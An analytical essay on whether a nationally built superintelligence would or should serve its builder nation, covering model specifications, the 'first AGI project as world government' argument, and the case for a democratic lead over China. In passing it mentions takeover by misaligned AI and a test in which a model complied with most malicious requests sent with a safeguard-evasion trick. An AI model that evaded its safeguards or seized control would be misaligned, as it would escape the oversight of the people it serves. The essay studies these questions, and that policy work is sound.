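# Whether a superintelligence built by one nation would or should serve that nation

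## What would it mean for a superintelligence to serve one nation?

A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than the best humans in virtually every field. Nobody has built one yet, but several companies are trying, and the American ones are all subject to US law. If a state, or a company under its power, builds one first, people at home and abroad will want to know whose interests it advances. Answering them requires predicting whom the system would serve and deciding, on ethical and legal grounds, whom it should serve. The two answers can differ, since a government may have obligations to foreigners that it does not intend to meet.

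Artificial general intelligence (AGI), the step before superintelligence, is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work humans can do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, defines it more measurably, as AI that outperforms at least 90% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rapid change after that point because such a system could do research. Research effort worldwide now grows by less than 5% a year, while the total cognitive labour of AI systems grows more than 500 times as fast as that of humans. They argue that once AI's cognitive labour rivals that of humans, a century of technological progress could fit into less than ten years. Writers on AI call a rapid rise in which AI speeds up the making of better AI an intelligence explosion. The argument assumes that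 current trends will continue up to and beyond the point where AI matches human researchers, which nobody can check yet.

A builder with a large enough head start might hold a decisive strategic advantage, a lead that would let it dominate all rivals. Superintelligence does not guarantee this advantage, because two states might reach it within weeks of each other, or the leader might depend on machines that only another country makes.

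### Orders and goals

What it means for a superintelligence to serve a nation depends on whether it takes instructions or acts autonomously. An instruction-taking system, often called a genie, carries out the orders of whoever controls it. An autonomous sovereign acts on its own to pursue goals its builders gave it in advance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised this distinction.

If a superintelligence follows instructions, whom it serves depends on who controls it. Some person or office has to give the instructions on the nation's behalf, so the system serves the nation only as far as they want it to, and only while they have control. If an election, a coup or a theft of credentials gave someone else control, the system would follow that person's instructions instead.

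Whether an autonomous sovereign serves a nation depends on its goals. A corrupt minister's orders may have no effect on it, which is the appeal of the design. The drawbacks are that mistakes in its goals persist, and that its builders must decide in advance many questions that nations normally leave to politics. These include whether emigrants and children not yet born count as part of the nation, and what to do when half the citizens want something the other half detests.

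Most realistic designs combine obedience with limits. Today's chatbots follow their users' instructions within limits that the developers set, and a government system could likewise follow most orders but refuse a few kinds outright.

### Four senses of "serve"

A superintelligence could serve its home country in at least four ways. It might obey the state's officials. It might have goals that favour the country's citizens. It might send them most of the gains it produces, in money, goods or health. Or it might protect their way of life, including their laws, customs and institutions. A humanity-wide mandate differs from all four because the system's goals would count the interests of all people, wherever they live.

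Suppose one nation's system designs a cure for a deadly infectious disease while supplies are still short. The government, facing an election, orders it to withhold doses from a province that votes for the opposition. A system that serves the nation by obeying its officials would comply, while one whose goals favour citizens would send the doses anyway and treat foreigners early only where that stops the infection from crossing the border.

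Suppose a nation's superintelligence develops a treatment during an epidemic. If serving the nation means maximizing its wealth, the system might sell the first doses abroad at the highest price it can get and pay the proceeds to citizens, even though rich foreigners would then recover before poor compatriots. If serving the nation means protecting its way of life, and its people have long insisted on the right to refuse treatment, the system would leave the choice to patients, even if compulsory treatment would end the epidemic soonest and prevent more deaths. A system meant to serve all of humanity would send the first doses wherever they would save the most lives, which may well be in another country.

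The five often agree. When a disease is contagious enough and the cure is cheap, treating everyone quickly pleases officials, protects citizens and costs little. They differ when something is scarce or when somebody gains by withholding it.

Obedience also differs from the other three. Officials can order a system to help the whole world, or only themselves, so an obedient system has a national mandate (goals or instructions that put one nation's interests above those of other people) only if the people who control it give it one. Citizens may also vote for a mandate to serve all of humanity because that is what they value.

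### From a builder's choice to a system's behaviour

Developers write a model specification that sets out the goals, limits and chain of authority they train an AI to follow. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its document a constitution.

Writing the document doesn't change the system, so developers next use it to train the system. They collect sample situations, have people or other AI models score the system's answers against the text, and adjust the system's internal numbers so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Then they test it on new situations. Training gives the system tendencies, which may match the text in every case the developers tried but depart from it in a case they never imagined. Researchers use the word "alignment" for the problem of making an AI behave as its builders intend.

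A national mandate can fail because its wording is vague, because training did not instil it, or because somebody rewrites it. Developers revise their specifications and train new versions, so the power to amend a specification may matter more than its current text. If a minister can quickly change a specification that commits the system to all humanity, the system serves humanity only while the minister leaves that commitment in place.

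### The first project as a world government

In *Thoughts on AGI and world government* (2026), William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought start from that power to amend and argue that the first AGI project could turn into a de facto world government.

1. Assume that alignment is achievable. The project must then choose a constitution or model specification for its AGI.
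2. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the last word wherever the document is unclear, and whenever anyone wants to change it. By default, then, the project controls its AGI and the later systems that the AGI builds.
3. If there is a large enough intelligence explosion, AGI soon leads to superintelligence, and the project gains a decisive strategic advantage unless others check it quickly. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army at great speed, disarm other powers without bloodshed, or stop anyone else from building a rival system.
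4. At some moment, therefore, the project decides what happens next for the world. It could hand power back, for instance by publishing the model or giving it to elected leaders, but the choice would belong to the project.

The conclusion depends on progress being fast and continuing long enough to produce a very large gap, and on the project achieving this without relying on outsiders. MacAskill and Hadshar claim only that nobody can rule these conditions out. They also list other outcomes, including a slow, undramatic transition and a takeover by misaligned AI, and they describe the note as unfinished and its recommendations as weakly held.

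Much also depends on who runs the project. A private company is the least likely to end up ruling, in their view, because its government has far more hard power and can monitor or seize it. A government-led project has no stronger government above it at home, but foreign states could still restrain it and gain access to the model by threatening war or withholding parts that chipmakers need. A consortium of several governments would be harder to restrain, since it could contain the whole chip supply chain and would leave fewer adversaries outside.

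If the argument is right, a system that serves one nation by obeying its officials would also govern foreigners who have no vote there. If the argument is wrong, because rivals catch up or bottlenecks limit what the system can do, the system is one very valuable national asset among others, and the dispute is mostly about who gets the gains.

MacAskill and Hadshar think that taking the scenario seriously makes it more desirable for governments to lead the first project, for several democracies to share control under a temporary agreement, and for countries outside it to receive large benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty. Their main worry is autocracy, which they illustrate with a toy calculation. If there is a 20% chance that any one democratic leader tries to seize the project, and *n* leaders must conspire to succeed, the chance falls to 0.2 to the power *n*, or 0.16%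 for four countries. This assumes that each leader's decision is independent of the others'. Ebenezer Dukakis, a reader who replied to the note, doubted this because citizens often agree more with like-minded foreigners than with political opponents at home, so one political movement could capture several members at once. If the leaders' decisions were perfectly correlated, the chance for four countries would still be 20%.

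They are also less committed to giving all of humanity a say than one might expect. They point out that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while extending representation to all eight billion adds roughly one or two more. This comparison is persuasive only if each tenfold increase is worth about the same, and the last step adds nearly everyone on Earth. Even if the reasoning is accepted, it applies only to who should hold power. A coalition of a few democracies could still write a specification that counts everybody's interests.

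### What "built by one nation" covers

A nation can be the builder in several ways, and the difference lies largely in who writes and amends the specification.

Private laboratories working under one state's law usually build AI today. The company decides what its models are for, and the state sets limits through laws, contracts and threats. MacAskill and Hadshar expect that a privately built AGI would by default be aligned to the chief executive or to the company's governance, which ultimately means its largest shareholders. They also expect the government to step in once the stakes are clear, hastily turning the private project into a state project without foreign partners.

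In a public-private project, the state supplies money, data or laboratories, and companies supply models and computing power. Contracts settle who may use the results, and the companies can keep control of the model. In a state-run project, officials own the system and set its goals. Whether they would use it for the citizens or for themselves is a separate problem.

### The American position in late 2026

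The U.S. government's terminology can now cause confusion on this subject. On 29 September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". For now the two terms have the same legal meaning, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), and Trump's science adviser had until late November to propose a new definition, which only Congress can enact. The existing definition, in the U.S. Code's *Definitions*, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans define, including a spam filter.

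The largest federal programme is the Genesis Mission, which Trump created by executive order in November 2025 and which the Department of Energy leads. It aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade by giving scientists access to AI and large computers. It bears only a slight resemblance to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, though people have compared the two. Teams from national laboratories, universities and companies apply for funding. They typically keep ownership of what they invent, while the government gets rights to use it, as MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS* (2026) describes.

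The Genesis Mission's funding is modest for the field. About 15 agencies have committed more than $5 billion, and industry has committed another $2.5 billion in computing, model access and similar support, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. By comparison, Anthropic alone recently raised $65 billion. Genesis makes the state a customer and patron of the laboratories and might well bring Americans more of the gains, but it gives officials no evident power over what values the companies train into their models.

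Trump and the leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on the same day as the renaming order. The companies agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, bring in an outside auditor, and send the reports to an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary and no one can enforce it in court. The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

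Officials and the signatories agreed on 3 December that the companies would have the internal team and the auditor in place by the end of 2026 and aim for a first review by the board committee by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These measures concern whether a model behaves as its maker intends, not whose good the maker should intend. The accord's stated aim, a positive future for "the American people and the world", would fit either a national mandate or a humanity-wide one. Trump was less ambiguous at the signing, where he said "Whoever wins super intelligence wins", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

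Ownership is a firmer form of state involvement. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), distinguishes "hard" nationalisation, where the government owns the companies outright, from "soft" nationalisation through equity stakes or profit-sharing. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% public stake in the large AI companies. According to Techdirt's scornful *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism* (2026), Trump has talked of stakes that "could be given to the American public", and OpenAI reportedly offered 5% of itself, worth about $42.6 billion at its March valuation.

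In October, Anthropic instead pledged 5% of its shares, subject to shareholder approval, to a public benefit fund that the company itself would own, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026).

The effect of a government stake in an AI laboratory would depend on the rights attached to it. Shares that only pay dividends would send gains to citizens without changing the model specification. The "golden share" that the government took in U.S. Steel lets officials veto some of the company's decisions, and a similar share in an AI laboratory could give them power over the specification. The federal government now holds stakes in 41 companies, according to a Cato Institute count reported in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*, which lists examples in steel, chips and minerals. Trump has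 mused about adding Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use.

Thierer objects to every version because officials would choose which firms and technical approaches deserve support. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation. Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterm elections, and some have signalled that they want to investigate the stakes the government already holds.

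## Why do some argue that democracies must build it first?

Many people in AI companies and in Washington want democracies to build superintelligence first because they expect an autocracy to build it otherwise. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case in June 2024 in "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of his online book *Situational Awareness*. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made it that October in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" and several times since. In one version, known as the entente strategy, a coalition of democracies would gain a lead in powerful AI and use it to set terms for other states. The physicist Max Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, attributes the name to Amodei and the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, and argues that the strategy would harm American security.

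The argument has five premises:

1. Superintelligence will give its holders decisive power over states that lack it.
2. Somebody will build it soon, whether or not democracies do.
3. The builder's political system will shape the rules that the superintelligence follows.
4. Democracies would use it better than autocracies would.
5. A lead over rivals gives the leader time to make the system safe.

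Therefore, democracies should build it first and keep their lead as large as they can.

Proponents rarely lay the argument out this way, and they can reach its conclusion by two routes. Someone who mainly fears conquest or repression by autocracies needs every premise except the one about time. Someone who mainly fears that developers will lose control of the system needs to show that rivals will build it anyway, that a lead buys time, and that democracies are likely to use that time more carefully, since a two-year Chinese lead would give Chinese developers the same extra time. Both routes also assume that democracies can win the lead and hold it, an assumption missing from the five premises.

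### How much power would a lead give?

Aschenbrenner makes the strongest claim about power. He expects superintelligence to supply billions of automated scientists and engineers, who would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. His main analogy is the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition destroyed the Iraqi army in a 100-hour ground war. By his account, the coalition had no more troops than Iraq, but its technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. It lost 292 people, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough if AI improves itself quickly. He even expects that the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons before the rival could use them, for instance by locating its submarines or sending in swarms of tiny drones.

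The Gulf War shows that a technological lead of decades can win a conventional war. It is not evidence that superintelligence would produce such a lead within a few years, or that the lead would defeat a country with nuclear weapons, which Iraq did not have. Those two claims rest only on Aschenbrenner's forecast of what automated research could do.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei imagines a data centre that does the work of 100 million geniuses, with 10 million working on military strategy and another 10 million on making drones. A nation three years behind, he writes, could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines. He is less certain than Aschenbrenner about nuclear weapons, and claims only that nobody can be confident that nuclear deterrence would hold (*The Adolescence of Technology*, January 2026). He also argues that AI could let several autocratic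 blocs repress their own people indefinitely, even if none of them could conquer the others. Part of his case for a democratic lead would therefore still apply if superintelligence gave nobody decisive power.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) relies on an even weaker claim. Anthropic describes a continuing contest in which the leader gets to shape the rules and norms of AI, and rejects the image of a race with a finish line.

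Critics doubt that a lead in AI models would turn into military dominance so directly. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks what it would be leading in, by how much and for how long. Wars also depend on manufacturing, energy, minerals, engineers and alliances. If AI became powerful enough to make all of these irrelevant, he adds, it is unclear why the United States would still control it. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* (2025) points out that somebody still has to build the new weapons and get them through the Pentagon's procurement system. Aschenbrenner would reply that robots will build the factories, but that would take time, which rivals could use to catch up or attack.

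### Would somebody else build it?

In January 2026 Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, requiring enough data and computing power, so if one company refuses to build it, others will build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, he argued, autocracies would carry on because nobody could make them stop.

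Aschenbrenner thinks a treaty banning superintelligence would fail. Arms control worked in the 1980s because the United States and the Soviet Union each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by secretly building more. A ban on superintelligence would be more like a ban on the last few weapons, because if a lead of a few months is decisive, a government that cheated for that long could dominate everybody else. This objection depends on the lead being decisive. If the advantage from cheating were small or slow to arrive, the other parties would have time to notice and respond.

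He also had to show that China could compete, since many people in 2024 thought American chip controls had already ensured that it couldn't. He predicted that China could outbuild the United States, noting that in the previous decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. He also thought security at American AI companies was so poor that China could easily steal their algorithms.

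Two years later, Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead. The gap in chips was much larger. According to an analysis of Huawei's and Nvidia's product plans, the total computing power of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 would be 4% of Nvidia's, falling to 2% in 2027. Anthropic says Chinese companies still keep up by smuggling chips, renting computers in other countries and using distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one.

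Anthropic argues that governments could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by closing these channels. But the same evidence weakens the claim that others would build superintelligence just as soon without the Americans. Companies that copy the leading models would probably slow down somewhat if those models improved more slowly. They wouldn't stop, since Anthropic says they have excellent researchers, cheap energy and plenty of their own data.

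### Why would the builder's politics matter?

Anthropic makes the most direct link between politics and the behaviour of AI. It argues that the political systems in which people build the most advanced AI will shape its rules and norms, and that these will help determine whether the technology is safe and "whose interests it ultimately serves". As evidence that Chinese companies take less care, it reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested how models respond to plainly malicious requests made with a common trick for getting round safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528, a Chinese model, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

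These figures show that some Chinese companies were less careful than their American competitors. They don't show that autocracy was the cause, because companies that are behind and short of computing power may spend less on safety under any government. They also don't measure whether a model serves the right people, since a model could refuse every malicious request from the public and still obey a dictator. In the United States, companies write the model specifications, so democratic politics influences the models only indirectly.

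The case against autocracies is stronger when it concerns how they would use AI. Autocrats have always needed police, soldiers and informers, some of whom refuse the worst orders. Amodei argues that AI would remove this limit on repression. Aschenbrenner describes police robots that never disobey and lie detectors that find every dissenter, which would leave no way to overthrow the ruler. Anthropic points to Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies already use facial recognition and biometric data to control the population.

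Aschenbrenner says he doesn't know which values are right, so he prefers democracies, which can correct their errors and let people with very different values live as they choose. He doesn't claim that democracies have better values.

Amodei trusts democracies only conditionally. He ranks those that are competitive in AI second on his list of actors who might misuse it to seize power, behind only the Chinese Communist Party. AI tools need few people to operate them, so a democratic government could use them to get round the safeguards that normally stop it from turning its army and intelligence services on its own citizens. He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He argues that democracies should use AI for national defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He would ban mass surveillance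 and mass propaganda at home, and would allow fully autonomous weapons only with great caution. His argument that democracies would use superintelligence better therefore applies only to those that keep to these limits, and he observes that some of the existing safeguards are eroding.

### Would the leader use the time?

Aschenbrenner suggests that developers might need to pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that they can still control their systems. They could do so with a two-year lead, but with a two-month lead they would almost certainly press on for fear that China would overtake them. Amodei made the same point in January when he described a lead as a buffer that democracies could "spend" on building more carefully. He proposed creating that lead by denying autocracies chips and the machines that make them.

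Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, co-wrote *The Bitter Struggle: Superintelligence, Superpowers, and the Fate of the World* (2026). According to GZERO Media's *The high-stakes race to control AI, with Ben Buchanan*, he argues that the United States should build a technological lead over China and then use it to put safety first. This plan depends on leaders who can recognise when they are far enough ahead and are willing to slow down while rivals are still chasing them.

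Anthropic describes two scenarios for 2028. In the good one, American policymakers close the loopholes in chip controls and stop distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. If an American company then releases a model that is as big an advance as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which finds and exploits software flaws on its own, China does not have a similar one until 2029 or 2030. In the bad scenario, policymakers do nothing or loosen the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, cheap enough to spread through poorer countries, and good enough to help China's hackers break into infrastructure around the world.

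Anthropic offers these scenarios as illustrations and doesn't assign them probabilities. In its good scenario, the lead is still growing and American AI supports an economic boom, but nobody slows down to make the models safer. A country can use its lead to get further ahead or to proceed more cautiously, but it can't use the same months for both.

Amodei has since argued that democracies should now use some of their lead to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, called on companies to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up, because AI had been advancing very fast since about the summer. Under his plan, companies would first let independent evaluators work inside them. AI companies in democratic countries would then coordinate their pace, and eventually the whole world would do so.

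This is a change from January, when he thought substantial slowing impossible. But he still holds that refusing to build AI would hand it to authoritarian powers. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he wants democracies to keep their lead over China and does not want companies to halt training. He may now want to use the buffer he described in January, which would reconcile the two positions. His final stage still faces the problem he raised then, because he saw no way to enforce a slowdown on autocracies.

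According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the proposal, and OpenAI also agreed to admit evaluators. Trump rejected a slowdown and, according to Kumari, stressed the importance of keeping the American lead. His response counts against the premise about time, because although companies may voluntarily slow down a little, the head of the leading state, at least for now, treats its lead as something to keep.

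### Which premises does each author need?

| | Decisive power | Somebody will build it soon | The builder's politics shapes its rules | Democracies would use it better | A lead buys time for safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Yes, and a few months' lead might suffice | Yes | Yes | Yes, because a dictator could make his rule permanent | Yes |
| Amodei | Only in part, since repression at home is bad enough | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they accept limits | Yes |
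| Anthropic | Only a lasting advantage | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Buchanan, as GZERO Media reports him | No | Yes | No | Only that they would use the time more carefully | Yes |

Some official versions of the argument rest on fewer assumptions. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to race to AGI. That recommendation makes sense if AGI brings great power and China might get it first, whether or not a lead makes anyone safer. Chhabra (2025), in testimony to the Senate's foreign relations committee, likewise urged the United States and its allies to keep "as large of a lead as possible". People who want a lead so that there is time for safety work would at some point have to accept a smaller one.

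### The companies' interests

Anthropic would profit from many of the policies it recommends. Tighter chip controls and penalties for distillation would hold back its Chinese competitors, and it wants the government to promote exports of American AI. In January 2026 The Decoder noted that Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and a partnership with Palantir, a contractor that helps the American immigration authorities track migrants. Anthropic filed a draft for a stock market listing in June, the same month Amodei published his policy essay, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that Anthropic claims a potential market of $30 trillion. OpenAI, Aschenbrenner's former employer, sells competing models and would benefit from much the same policies.

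An interest in a conclusion is a good reason to look for independent evidence, though it doesn't make the conclusion false. Such evidence is especially needed on how far behind Chinese companies are and how much of their progress comes from distillation, since the American companies that report this hold much of the data. Some of Amodei's proposals would also restrict his own company. He wants independent experts to test the most powerful models and the government to be able to block their release. He also lists AI companies among those who might misuse AI to gain power. Critics reply that Anthropic stokes fear to limit competition, and large companies do bear the cost of regulation more easily than small ones.

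### From who builds it to whom it serves

Even if all five premises are true and democracies should build superintelligence first, it doesn't follow that the system should serve the democracy that builds it.

Either a democracy or an autocracy could build the system, and either could give it a national mandate or a humanity-wide one. The argument gives a reason to prefer a democratic builder, but no reason for that builder to prefer one mandate over the other. All five premises would still be true if a democracy built the system first, used its lead to make it safe, and then trained it to count the interests of everyone on Earth.

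Even if a democracy should build superintelligence first, it takes a further claim to show that the system should serve that nation. The claim might be that a government owes more to its citizens than to foreigners, or that voters won't pay for a system that doesn't favour them. Both may be right, but they need their own arguments, which would apply to any nation that built the system.

People who want a democracy to build superintelligence first tend to cite the interests of foreigners. Amodei says the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from their government's use of AI. Anthropic warns that if authoritarian regimes led the transition to powerful AI, it would probably go worse for their own citizens and for everyone else. People who argue this way can still think that a nation may give its own citizens some priority, but they can't consistently treat foreigners as if they didn't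 matter. A democracy that used its superintelligence to dominate or impoverish other countries would lose part of the justification for letting it go first.

An argument from national security alone leads more directly to a mandate to serve one nation. On this argument, Americans would be in danger if China had superintelligence and they did not, so the United States must have it first and use it for American defence. The reasoning doesn't depend on democracy, and a Chinese official could apply it just as logically to China. Aschenbrenner combines the two arguments, writing that "the free world must prevail" and that America must build AI for its own defence.

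Aschenbrenner argues that American companies would have a duty to work with the armed forces and intelligence agencies while the race lasts. Once the United States was certain to win, it would promise China and other adversaries not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, if they agreed not to build dangerous systems of their own. This would be benefit sharing (giving other nations access to the products or income of advanced AI) without power sharing (giving them a say in how it is used). His hope that people with radically different values will flourish seems to include foreigners, though only the United States could guarantee it.

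Amodei's answer has changed. In "Machines of Loving Grace", according to Arena Magazine, he hoped that AI would give the democracies "robust military superiority" and lead to "an eternal 1991", a lasting victory for liberal capitalism. By June 2026 he wanted a coalition of sovereign states that would share chips, defend one another and help bring the benefits of AI to developing countries. The coalition would begin with democracies and ideally grow to include the whole world. He also wanted autonomous weapons to answer to courts and legislatures as well as to commanders. In a January essay about the survival of humanity, he wrote of an AI that works "on our behalf" and is not the tool of an oppressive government. That is close to a mandate to serve all of humanity, but his policy proposals concern what states should do and don't require anyone to train an AI that way.

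As GZERO Media reports it, Buchanan's argument is about whether the United States should pursue a lead or safety first. Engineers could make a system reliably safe and then direct it to serve the nation that built it or not.

Anthropic describes its mission as making sure that humanity comes through the AI transition safely, and the purpose of a lead in AI as protecting the national security of the United States and other democracies. These aims could conflict, for example if a system could make Americans slightly safer by leaving another country much more vulnerable. Anthropic holds that democratically elected governments should be responsible for the rules that help determine whose interests AI serves. But an elected government could favour its own citizens or give everyone's interests equal weight.

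## Is the appeal to democratic values a cover for national advantage?

Critics of the case for a democratic lead make three charges. The first is that companies and officials talk up a race with China because doing so wins them contracts, subsidies and light regulation. The second is that a state can be democratic at home and still treat foreigners badly, because they have no vote in it. The third is that talk of democratic values ends up justifying an AI that favours one nation, whatever the speakers intend. Any of these could be true while the others are false. A company might promote the race out of greed and still be right that democracies should win it.

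### Who gains from talk of a race?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim investigated the motives behind this appeal in *When the chips are down*, an unpublished paper from April 2026. Liu, a journalist, told much of the same story in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. She traces the idea of an AI race through newspaper advertisements, congressional testimony, lobbying campaigns and company submissions to the government, noting who warned about China and what they wanted at the time. She also quotes specialists on Chinese policy. Her examples start in 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030.

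| Year | Who warned about China | What they wanted |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Sam Altman of OpenAI, who told intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" | Billions of dollars in government funding |
| 2018 | Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook, before the Senate after a scandal over users' data | Freedom to develop technologies such as facial recognition |
| 2021 | A national commission on AI, chaired by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive | Five times as much Pentagon spending on AI, and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment |
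| 2024 | A campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Defeat of a California bill that required safety tests |
| 2025 | OpenAI, advising the White House on its AI Action Plan | Faster construction of data centres, more government use of AI, and looser copyright rules |

One official later concluded that Altman's claim was only a sales pitch. Defence contractors did well in the same period. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Palantir, whose chief executive said that either America or its adversaries would "own AI", won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

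In these examples, people who warned about China often stood to gain if officials believed them, but this doesn't show that the warnings caused the spending. The Pentagon had its own reasons to want AI, and in 2019 the defence secretary asked technology companies for help. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed the academic and policy literature and traced the idea of an AI cold war largely to officials and commentators who see AI as a key to national security.

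Better evidence of self-interest comes from companies that use the goal of beating China to argue for opposite policies. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese AI developers, says that beating China requires strict controls on chip exports. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls misguided and says America wins by sharing its technology. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. People can honestly disagree about how to compete, but each company's strategy for beating China would also help its own sales.

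Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative* calls the Chinese threat "nothing more than a performative manipulation" that justifies an unpopular technology. It cites a Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed data centres in their area. This opposition gives the industry a reason to invoke China, but it doesn't show that everyone who does so is pretending. Axios reporters found that President Biden's senior officials kept bringing up China in private conversations, where they had little reason to pretend, so their fear was probably sincere. But according to the reporters, the officials cared far more about keeping China from getting there first than about the ethical problems they also raised, so their fear was largely about national advantage.

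Several of the people behind Biden's chip controls came from research institutes that had no chips or models to sell. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, funded two of the most influential institutes. The foundation has close links with Anthropic and, under its new name, is Transformer's main funder, as Transformer discloses.

A speaker's motive matters most when listeners have to take the speaker's word for a fact. Alexandr Wang, then head of the defence contractor Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times more on AI than the United States. Few listeners could have checked this, and Scale won a $249 million Pentagon contract in 2022. The most important of these hard-to-check claims is that China is racing to build superintelligence.

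### Is China racing?

When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told his colleagues that people were calling it AI's "Sputnik moment". Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, ask how real the AI race is. A good model from one company shows that China can compete, but it reveals little about what China's government is trying to build.

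Chinese officials do not mention AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ Initiative, their most comprehensive plan for AI. They want to spread AI through existing industries, partly to raise growth and cope with demographic problems. In the March 2026 five-year plan, they say only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Transformer adds that the government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state project on the American model would need.

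The heads of DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI have said they want to build AGI. But Zhipu raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Some of China's leading scientists also doubt that enlarging language models, the main American method, will produce AGI. Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI institute in Beijing, and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think AGI must be able to interact with the physical world.

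Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find no clear sign in China's public conduct that China is trying to reach superintelligence first. They doubt that even Washington has been racing consistently, because it has repeatedly loosened its chip controls and now allows some sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 to China.

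However, some evidence suggests that China is racing to develop AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) calls the race narrative largely a fiction, but it also cites a trillion-yuan investment by the Bank of China and a report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Congress that China is running several AI races at once and that Americans can't dismiss its ambitions, as Capelouto (2026) reports in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*. Chan mostly means races to make AI cheaper, put it into machines and get people to use it, but he still favours export controls.

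China could have a secret programme that its published plans don't mention. But a very large one would need many advanced chips, and China appears to be badly short of them, according to Anthropic's own figures. It therefore seems more likely that China's government wants to be strong in AI generally and has not, so far, committed to building superintelligence first.

This weakens the premise that somebody else will build superintelligence soon if the democracies don't. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes the existing race to AGI as mostly between American companies. If OpenAI stopped, its most likely successor would be another American company, subject to the same laws, and the US government could slow them all at once without immediately giving up the country's lead. That lead would still shrink if Chinese developers kept working, and China's aims could change. Rendall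 and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition and its risks are real, but thinks a strategy based on an incomplete understanding of them could do more harm than the threat itself.

None of this removes the worry about how autocracies use AI, since surveillance like that in Xinjiang requires neither superintelligence nor a race.

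### Does democracy at home restrain a state abroad?

*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a Current Affairs reply to Amodei's January essay, attacks his division of the world into democracies and autocracies. Amodei says the Chinese people would suffer most from their government's AI, and the article takes this as an admission that authoritarianism is internal to a country, which doesn't make that country dangerous to others. It argues that anyone deciding whether a state can safely hold powerful weapons should ask whether it threatens people beyond its borders.

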